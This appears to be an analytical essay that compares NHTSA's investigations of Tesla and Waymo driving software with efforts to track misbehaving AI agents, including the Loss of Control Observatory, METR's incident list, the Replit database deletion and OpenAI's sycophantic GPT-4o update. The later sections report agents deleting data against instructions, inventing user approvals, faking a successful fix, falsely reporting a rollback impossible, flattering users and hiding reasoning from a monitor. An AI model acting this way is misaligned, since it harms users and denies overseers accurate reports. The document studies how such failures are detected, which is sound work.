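
### Complaints about unexpected braking

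In late 2021 a growing number of owners told NHTSA that their Teslas had braked sharply on a clear road while Autopilot or cruise control was on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had 354 complaints when it opened a preliminary evaluation in February 2022. It had 758 by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for information (NHTSA, 2022).

Publicity probably explains part of the increase. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the case and several news stories. A technical change is also a plausible cause. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing radar and cameras with cameras alone, and some of the pattern in its complaint and field data matched that change.

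By June 2026 NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731, about 22 times as many. Without duplicates, there were 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, or about one for every 27 cars, but NHTSA had identified no crashes. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds and stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. If anyone who crashed would have reported it, then probably fewer than one in about 8,600 incidents led to a crash.

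NHTSA closed the case without a recall, citing the low demonstrated hazard, though it added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The decision fits the generic risk matrix, which gives low priority to faults that cause only minor injuries.

Tesla released two software updates within weeks of the case opening, in February and March 2022, partly to reduce unexpected braking. Reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well be the reason, but owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped reporting it. The evaluation took more than four years, against a target of 120 days, and by the end few of the cars probably still ran the software their owners had complained about.

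An investigation into Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a car short distances with a phone app, also ended after software updates. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) shows that the agency opened it after reviewing complaints and media reports. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries, and that most crashes happened at low speed and caused minor damage.

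### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Complaints were of little use in the investigation that led to Tesla's largest recall of driving software. The investigation began in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into emergency vehicles (NHTSA, 2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. Only 12 of the remaining 467 appeared in owners' complaints, while 421 appeared in media reports or in crash reports that companies must file (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). A driver who wasn't watching the road may not blame the car or may not want to draw attention to the crash.

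The 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, it left a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, often by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

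To test whether drivers had been paying attention, investigators used video and vehicle data to work out when each hazard first came into view. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results for 109 of the crashes in which the car hit something ahead. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for more than ten. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where investigators could check the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

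These results could equally support blaming the drivers. NHTSA based its case against Tesla on a comparison with other manufacturers' systems. It found that Autopilot controlled more of the driving than was justified given its weak checks on the driver's attention. Autopilot also resisted drivers' steering adjustments and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. Because foreseeable misuse counts, as in the truck wheels case, NHTSA did not have to show that the software had malfunctioned.

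NHTSA did not know how often cars using Autopilot crashed. Tesla generally received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Most rival companies learned of crashes from customers' claims, so comparing the companies' totals would have been misleading. Investigators looked at the circumstances of each crash instead.

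Tesla also changed Autopilot while NHTSA was investigating it. In July 2023 the agency wrote to Tesla about a setting that let people drive for long periods without a prompt to put their hands on the wheel. According to Autobody News' *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe*, NHTSA was concerned that more drivers would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it.

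NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December the company filed for a recall of all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with better warnings and controls.

### Checking whether an update worked

Tesla could send the update to its cars remotely, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts the cars that received the new software, but we can't tell from it whether their drivers now watch the road.

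NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy, a software update, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. A company that fixes a safety defect outside a recall avoids formally notifying owners and reporting its progress to the agency.

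The 20 crashes are hard to interpret. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. At that rate, about 75 would have happened in the four and a half months between the recall and the inquiry, and 20 is almost three quarters fewer. But reports can arrive months late, some cars got the update later than others, and drivers who disliked the new warnings may have used Autopilot less. To separate these effects, NHTSA would need to know how many miles drivers covered with Autopilot on before and after the update. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision.

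Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem even after every vehicle had the fix. Their software could drive them past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating its vehicles on 17 November 2025 and filed for a recall on 10 December. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified dated from after the update. CBT News gave the number of vehicles as 2,895. The later incidents may outnumber the earlier ones partly because NHTSA had more time to collect them. But if Waymo's installation record is right, they are good evidence that the update did not fully solve the problem.

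### The crash reports that companies must file

Many of the crashes in the Autopilot case came from reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 or fully automated system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The 30-second window matters because a driver may take over just before impact to correct something the software did. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

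NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports since then could reflect the new rules instead of safer software.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. It also leaves out incidents that don't end in a crash, such as a car running a red light at an empty junction. The senators asked NHTSA to collect both kinds of information. According to their letter, NHTSA regards the order as an early warning system, not a way to compare companies. That is reasonable for deciding whether to open a case, since a few similar crashes can be enough, but less helpful for deciding whether an update worked.

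The reports can also arrive too late to give much warning. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 such reports. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. One of the listed reports is also among the seven that NHTSA cites in its investigation of FSD in reduced visibility.

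NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold confidential business information. The senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted details of its crashes, and that NHTSA could reject such requests but did not appear to do so in Tesla's case. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a highway and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. In its report, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted the details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found similar entries in the federal records, described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

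The details matter because software can be on during a crash without causing it. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) covered a crash in which a Tesla killed a woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, as drivers apparently did in most of the sudden acceleration cases. Without such details, the public can't tell whether the software caused a crash, so redactions can also make Tesla's software look worse than it is.

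### FSD in glare and dust

The investigation of FSD in reduced visibility depended almost entirely on these mandatory reports. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had no owner complaints, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It still upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA closed the phone app case despite about 100 crashes, so severity evidently mattered more than the number of crashes.

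FSD relies on cameras alone, which glare, dust or smoke can partly blind. In 2021 Tesla introduced software meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The crashes seem to share a fault, even though no part broke.

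NHTSA made its definition of the alleged defect more precise during the investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect when its cameras were impaired and warn the driver in time. Investigators can test the later definition, for instance by shining a bright light into the cameras and measuring how long the warning takes. An AI agent could have a similar defect if it lost access to information it needed and carried on with its task without telling the user.

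The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla had known about it for some time before reporting it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the detection software. Tesla later concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. Even by the company's account, it would probably have made no difference to the other six. Nor would it necessarily have prevented those three, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time.

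Nine crashes are too few to measure how well the update works. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with the update affecting anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent of them. The count is also probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD on, and the agency believed this could have led to under-reporting.

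When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, lists six more crashes to examine. In July the agency sent Tesla further questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and in August it gave the company more time to answer some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

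### Traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, based on complaints, mandatory crash reports and news stories. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, 14 of which were crashes. Most involved a car running a red light or moving into an oncoming lane. Complaints were more useful here than in the visibility case, probably because an attentive driver notices when the car runs a red light, even if there is no crash.

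Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the issue there, but that doesn't show whether FSD would make the same mistake at other junctions.

By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and four media reports. It then sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which defines the alleged defect in two parts. FSD might respond to a signal, sign or lane marking in a way that could break traffic law, or it might fail to give the driver a clear and timely warning of its next move. NHTSA can judge the first part against the traffic code, a standard that does not depend on Tesla's design or on comparisons with other cars. The second part reflects the driver's role. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly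 sets off, even an attentive driver may not be able to stop it in time.

AI agents have no equivalent of the traffic code. A user's explicit instruction, such as not to delete anything, could sometimes play the same role. Many tasks leave much more room for disagreement about whether the agent did something wrong.

NHTSA's definition covers every version of FSD, so Tesla can't end the case simply by releasing a new one. But a single count could then combine failures from quite different versions of the software, so the agency asked which software and map versions each car was using at the time of the incident. It also requested monthly totals of the miles, days and trips people drove with FSD on and off. With both, investigators could compare the rate of violations between versions.

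For each crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state what FSD had detected, what it had planned to do and shown the driver, and what the driver did. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. A developer could reconstruct an AI agent's actions in much the same way if it had recorded the information the agent received, the commands the agent issued and the points at which the user could have stopped the agent.

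The agency also asked about every relevant change to the software, including any that Tesla might release in the next 120 days. For each one, Tesla had to say whether it would file for a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. NHTSA raised this question at the start, whereas with Autopilot, Tesla had already released some updates when the agency asked why they were not part of the recall.

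Tesla had trouble finding the incidents in its own records. Its searches for words people might use to describe a traffic violation also returned many unrelated records. By 12 January 2026, staff still had 8,313 records to review and could review about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to complete the more detailed answers for ten incidents a week, so the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks. NHTSA (2026) later extended one deadline to 13 April and does not appear to have announced an outcome.

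### The school zone petition

In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three video links. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate.

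Investigators may be able to establish that the violations happened if they can confirm the place and time of each video and how fast the cars were going. They cannot estimate how often such violations happen from three clips, because people are more likely to post a video of a robotaxi speeding than of one slowing down. They would also need Tesla's records to find out which software the cars were running and whether it had recognised the school zone.

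NHTSA's FSD cases depend partly on whether a driver had time to intervene, but in some of the robotaxis nobody can intervene. The petition covers Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September and has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Passengers may not notice that the car has entered a school zone, so pedestrians and other drivers may be best placed to report the speeding.

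## Searching social media posts for misbehaving AI agents

Three video links were enough for NHTSA to start reviewing how Tesla's robotaxis drive near schools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, gathers similar evidence about AI systems by searching millions of posts on the social network X. Its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for posts in which users show an AI system acting against their wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the project's method and its results for October 2025 to March 2026.

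They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the user or developer did not intend. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests. Critics complained that some of these tests were unrealistic or nudged the model towards bad behaviour, and a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Posts from people using AI for ordinary work largely avoid these problems.

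Clear scheming is hard to establish from a post, so the Observatory counts a broader category, scheming-related incidents. Each incident must involve an AI system acting against its user's intentions or concealing something, but not necessarily both. For example, a coding agent that openly deletes a database after being told to leave it alone would count.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

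The search collected a post if it mentioned AI, used a word associated with trouble or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. The words ranged from "exfiltrate" and "sandbagging" to "problem", "plan" and "yikes", so most of the matches had nothing to do with scheming. The researchers required an image or a link because they wanted transcripts. A shared link is hard to fake because it opens the conversation on the developer's own website, whereas anyone can doctor a screenshot. But agents often work in a command line or inside other software, where a screenshot may be the only record a user can post.

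The researchers then used a cheap, fast language model to filter for posts that might describe an AI system acting deceptively, autonomously or against its user's intent. They prompted it to keep borderline posts, because a later stage could still reject them, but it still removed 94.6 per cent of the posts.

Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, read the remaining posts, including any text in the images, and scored each one from 0 to 9. Its instructions were much stricter. It had to choose the lower of two scores when unsure and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. It also had to give low scores to jokes, adverts, complaints about political bias and behaviour the user had deliberately provoked. A post counted as credible if it scored 5 or more.

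| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the filter | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

The last step was to merge posts about the same event. Software grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action if the posts fell within 60 days and their wording overlapped at least a little. The researchers describe a manual review of every group with three or more posts, but their appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that review, so people may not have read every group. One event, in which an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox, accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of all the credible ones.

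The method still overcounted some incidents and undercounted others. Five posts about Replit, a coding service, became five incidents, although the researchers themselves described two as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of failures by several agents. One of the events, the deletion of a company's live database, seems to be a case that had made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The researchers also treated 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident, although the posts spanned 90 days and the researchers' rule was to split anything longer than 60. These errors probably don't change the total much, but the date of an "incident" may be only the date somebody posted about it.

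### How two incidents fared on the scale

In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people set up their own AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

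This was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. To reach 5 on the Observatory's scale, a post must include a clear transcript or screenshot, and scheming must explain the behaviour better than an ordinary mistake would. A score of 7 requires strong evidence, and the AI system must have either taken several strategic steps or noticeably concealed something. An 8 is for behaviour that is more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert. The agent had taken several steps to get its code accepted and had harmed a real person. It made little effort to hide the blog post, although some users reported that it also resubmitted its code under another name.

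The matplotlib case is also unusually well documented. Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Most posts on X describe incidents that only the poster witnessed.

In a more ordinary incident in March, Claude deleted a user's Downloads folder because it hadn't checked for symbolic links, which are shortcuts from one folder to another. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake in a clean-up script. Under the scale, a post that could easily describe an ordinary error should score 3, but this one scored at least 5. The screenshot may have shown something that the one-line summary leaves out, such as an instruction not to delete anything. If it didn't, the scorer counted an ordinary mistake as an incident. In another of the 698 incidents, a script deleted about ten times as many bookmarks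 as its user intended.

Borderline cases like these matter because 516 of the 698 incidents, or 74 per cent, scored exactly 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The scale also mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a 5 can mean strong evidence of something minor or partial evidence of something serious. A vehicle investigator would want to close the first case and look for more evidence in the second. The Observatory gives each post a separate score for harm, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't say how the 698 incidents scored on it. They report that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse.

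### Scheming or error

The researchers say the difficulty of distinguishing scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data. In one of the worst incidents, a user asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache, and the agent erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. That looks more like a misunderstood instruction than scheming. The researchers acknowledge that limited ability might better explain several of the most harmful cases they found.

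An agent's own explanation in a transcript is about as reliable a guide to the cause of its behavior as a driver's sincere memory of pressing the brake, even though it can seem to settle the question. One coding agent repeatedly reported that it had fixed a dashboard when it hadn't, then produced fake data that made the repair appear to work. When the user confronted it, the agent wrote that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A language model generates a plausible answer to whatever it is asked, and an accusing question is likely to produce something that reads like a confession.

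The reasoning a model writes before it acts may be better evidence, because it isn't a response to an accusation. But researchers have found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the model's output. Shaffer Shane et al. therefore advise extra caution with incidents supported mainly by reasoning text, and more confidence in those where the transcript shows what the system did.

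Agents that invent their user's permission are a particularly difficult case. Claude once wrote a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then attributed the message to the user. More examples turned up in the summer of 2026. In one, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an agent imitated its user's writing style to make up an instruction to delete a directory of source code.

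This looks like forgery, but the model may only have failed to stop at the end of its own turn. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns, so a model that doesn't stop may go on to write the user's next message. A developer could check this by comparing how often the model invents user messages when it needs approval and when nothing depends on them. If the rates are similar, a failure to stop is the better explanation. The problem is more worrying if the model invents messages mainly when it needs approval.

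In either case the agent acted on permission that nobody had given, and the developer would have to fix the problem. The court in the GM truck wheel case held that a record of failures can establish a defect even if the engineering cause hasn't been identified. The cause matters more when the developer has to choose a remedy or predict what else the agent might do.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a critique by Christopher Summerfield and others, who compared earlier scheming research with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language and argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes. The Observatory doesn't use artificial experiments, but it still relies on anecdotes, and the people who post them choose the striking ones. The *AI Incident Tracker*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts incidents from a public database that draws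 heavily on news. It attributes the overwhelming majority of AI system failures in that database to a lack of capability or robustness. The two projects cover different incidents, so this does not refute the Observatory's findings, but it suggests that error is a reasonable starting assumption.

### What a test on 52 posts can show

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. If their ratings for a post differed by more than two points, they discussed it until they came closer. The researchers then averaged the two ratings. Nine language models scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large differences most heavily. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts'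 consensus, at 0.77.

Claude agreed with the experts' average score about as well as another expert would have, which is a good result for a model that can read 183,420 posts. This does not show that Claude was more reliable than the experts. Averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, so almost any competent rater will agree better with the average than with either person. Suppose a third expert agreed with each of the other two at 0.70, and all three used the scale in the same way. The average of two such raters has a variance of (1 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.85 times that of one rater, so the third expert's agreement with that average would be 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.85), or about 0.76.

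With only 52 posts, the result is also imprecise. If we treat kappa as an ordinary correlation, the 95 per cent range for Claude's score is roughly 0.63 to 0.86. The researchers picked the best of nine models using the same posts on which they report its score, which tends to inflate that score.

The test is even less informative about false alarms. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts without any. In the real data, only about one filtered post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave that score to 0.25 per cent of the filtered posts, false alarms would make up half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

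A better check would be to draw 200 of the 895 posts at random and have people score them without seeing Claude's scores. If they gave 160 of them at least a 5, the true share among all 895 would probably be between 74 and 85 per cent. The researchers concentrated their own reading on high-scoring incidents and particular behaviours of interest, so the large group that scored 5 probably got the least attention. They would also need to sample the posts that the filter removed, since they don't report testing how many real incidents it missed.

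Authenticity is a separate problem, because experts and models would both give a convincing fake a high score. One screenshot appeared to show a Claude model trying to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises that reasoning for users. The researchers present this as possible evidence of a new kind of deception, but say they could not verify the image. To check a complaint, NHTSA's investigators would phone the vehicle's owner and write to the manufacturer. The Observatory could contact the person who posted the image, but it has no power to demand the developer's logs.

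### Why the count rose

The researchers' most prominent finding is that incidents increased 4.9-fold between the first 32 days of the study and the last 32. They compared this increase with two measures of how much people complained about AI on X.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
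| Posts left after the filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the filtered posts, the final period would have had about 110 instead of 319, a gap much too large to be chance. A regression in the paper gives a similar result, with incidents growing by about 47 per cent a month overall and by roughly 27 per cent a month after the researchers allowed for the growing number of posts. More talk about AI therefore explains some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

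However, the number of posts measures how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it. Several new agents and models came out during the study, including OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and new versions of OpenAI's Codex. Agents can do more damage than chatbots, and screenshots of their command logs are persuasive. If people switched from chatbots to agents, a larger share of their complaints would score 5 or more, even if no agent behaved worse than before.

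Publicity could have a similar effect. After one dramatic case spreads, as the inbox deletion did, other users learn what kind of behaviour is worth a screenshot. Their posts might then become more numerous and more convincing, and a comparison with the total number of posts would not reveal this.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use, more capable models, changes in reporting and worse behaviour could all have contributed to the rise in reports. Nobody can calculate a rate that would separate these causes without knowing how many sessions people ran. Following reports about a single version of one agent for several months would be a partial test. If its developer left it unchanged and reports still rose, the increase would have to come from greater use or attention.

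### The summer of 2026

Later figures make steadily worsening behaviour a less convincing explanation. In August 2026 newspapers, including The News International in *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), reported that incidents had risen from 158 in June to 306 in July. But July's rate was 9.9 a day, almost exactly the average for the last 32 days of the original study. The increase was so large mainly because June had been quiet, at 5.3 a day.

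The count then reached a new high. Sina reports 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. That is an increase of about 8 per cent in five months, and the use of agents probably grew faster over that time.

By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. News reports differ on whether that total counts only incidents since January 2026 or also those from earlier months. If it includes the original 698, the Observatory found 966 more in the following 150 days, or about 6.4 a day.

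Swings this big in the monthly counts are more likely to come from changes in what users were talking about, problems with particular products, or changes in the Observatory's own search than from changes in agents' use or behavior. People presumably didn't use agents half as much in June as in March, and it is hard to see why agents would have behaved twice as well. Publicity may have helped raise the July and August counts, since AI agents were in the news for attacking a software repository. An investigator who used the monthly totals to measure how dangerous agents were would have concluded, probably wrongly, that they became much safer by June and much more dangerous in July.

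Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that most of the year's cases came from software developers using AI at work. Most cases caused no significant harm, though the Observatory was placing a growing share in its higher severity classes. One case unrelated to coding came from an Australian gym member, whose OpenClaw agent removed another person from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back.

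The Observatory believes its figures are too low. A user has to notice the behaviour, think it worth reporting, have an X account, and be free to share work that may be confidential. Successful deception is especially likely to go unreported.

### Databases built from news

Older incident databases depend mainly on journalists to find incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from the public but draws heavily on news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds its AI incidents monitor automatically from news articles and also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

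| Source | Where incidents come from | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with an image or chat link | AI systems acting against users' intentions, covertly, or both | 1,664 by 9 August 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Largely news reports | Harm involving any AI system, including misuse by people | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Incidents and hazards involving any AI system | About 18,712 |

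*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives the number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database in three months. The Observatory identified three times as many, 464, in June and July alone. The gap is even wider for incidents involving agents, because the database covers much more than agents. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. For the original study period, Shaffer Shane and his co-authors found that the database had only a small fraction of their incidents, as reporters have little reason to write about something like a lost Downloads folder.

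News reports do have advantages. A journalist may have interviewed the people involved and asked the company for its side, which nobody has done for most posts on X. News-based databases are also more likely to contain cases in which somebody died or lost a lot of money. But entries can take days or months to appear, while the Observatory could in principle spot a post within minutes.

Journalists also take stories from social media, so the stories in a database built from news may still be unchecked. The OECD's monitor has an entry from July 2026 about a software company that supposedly laid off over 90 per cent of its developers because of Claude Fable 5. According to the OECD's summary, the claim came from a viral Reddit post. The monitor also isn't suited to counting agent failures. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) groups all of the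 Observatory's 300 or so incidents for July into one entry, because they reached the news as one story.

Developers have better evidence than either the Observatory or the news databases. In September 2026, *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. The Observatory found 338 incidents in its busiest 30 days. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the companies' episodes may include tests and trivial lapses, but company records evidently contain far more episodes than users post about.

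METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has compiled a much smaller list from its own tests and from companies' documents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly went against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, it could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or had not disclosed.

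## AI failures that users reported and AI failures that they did not

The Loss of Control Observatory can collect complaints about an AI system, but it can't read the logs or change the product, as the developer can. Replit, OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed a product after hearing from users, and two of the three have explained in some detail why their own tests missed the problem.

### One deleted database

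In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding service. After nine days, the agent deleted his database of business contacts, according to a news article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. The project was under a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything. Lemkin complained on X on 18 July. He posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show him all changes first (SFist, 2025).

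Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within two days. According to NDTV, he offered a refund, promised a post-mortem and said Replit was separating customers' development databases from their live ones. He also announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

One complaint was enough because it exposed a design flaw that let an agent doing development work alter live data. Replit could fix the flaw without knowing how often agents had done so. NHTSA sometimes acts on a handful of reports for a similar reason. But a single complaint cannot show how many other customers had lost data, and in his statement Masad described fixes but did not say what Replit's tests had shown.

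The agent also told Lemkin, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he would have reported a permanent loss in good faith.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

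Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could check their impression. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision.

User opinion had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users in the trial then responded favourably to the update, which helped to get it released.

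A model trained on users' ratings might learn which faults users overlook, which a car can't do. If users give an agent a thumbs-down when it admits that a task failed and a thumbs-up when it convincingly reports success, training on those ratings could lead to fewer complaints and more false reports of success. A developer that uses complaints to find faults would have to be careful about also training the agent to reduce them.

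ChatGPT's scale probably helped OpenAI notice the problem so quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, but not how many of them had used the new version. If only one in 100,000 weekly users had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. Almost everyone also got the update at about the same time, so it was an obvious possible cause when the feedback changed.

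### Why Anthropic took longer

Anthropic had a harder problem in August 2025, when users began to report that Claude's answers were getting worse. Three bugs were responsible. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the system choose worse responses than it should have.

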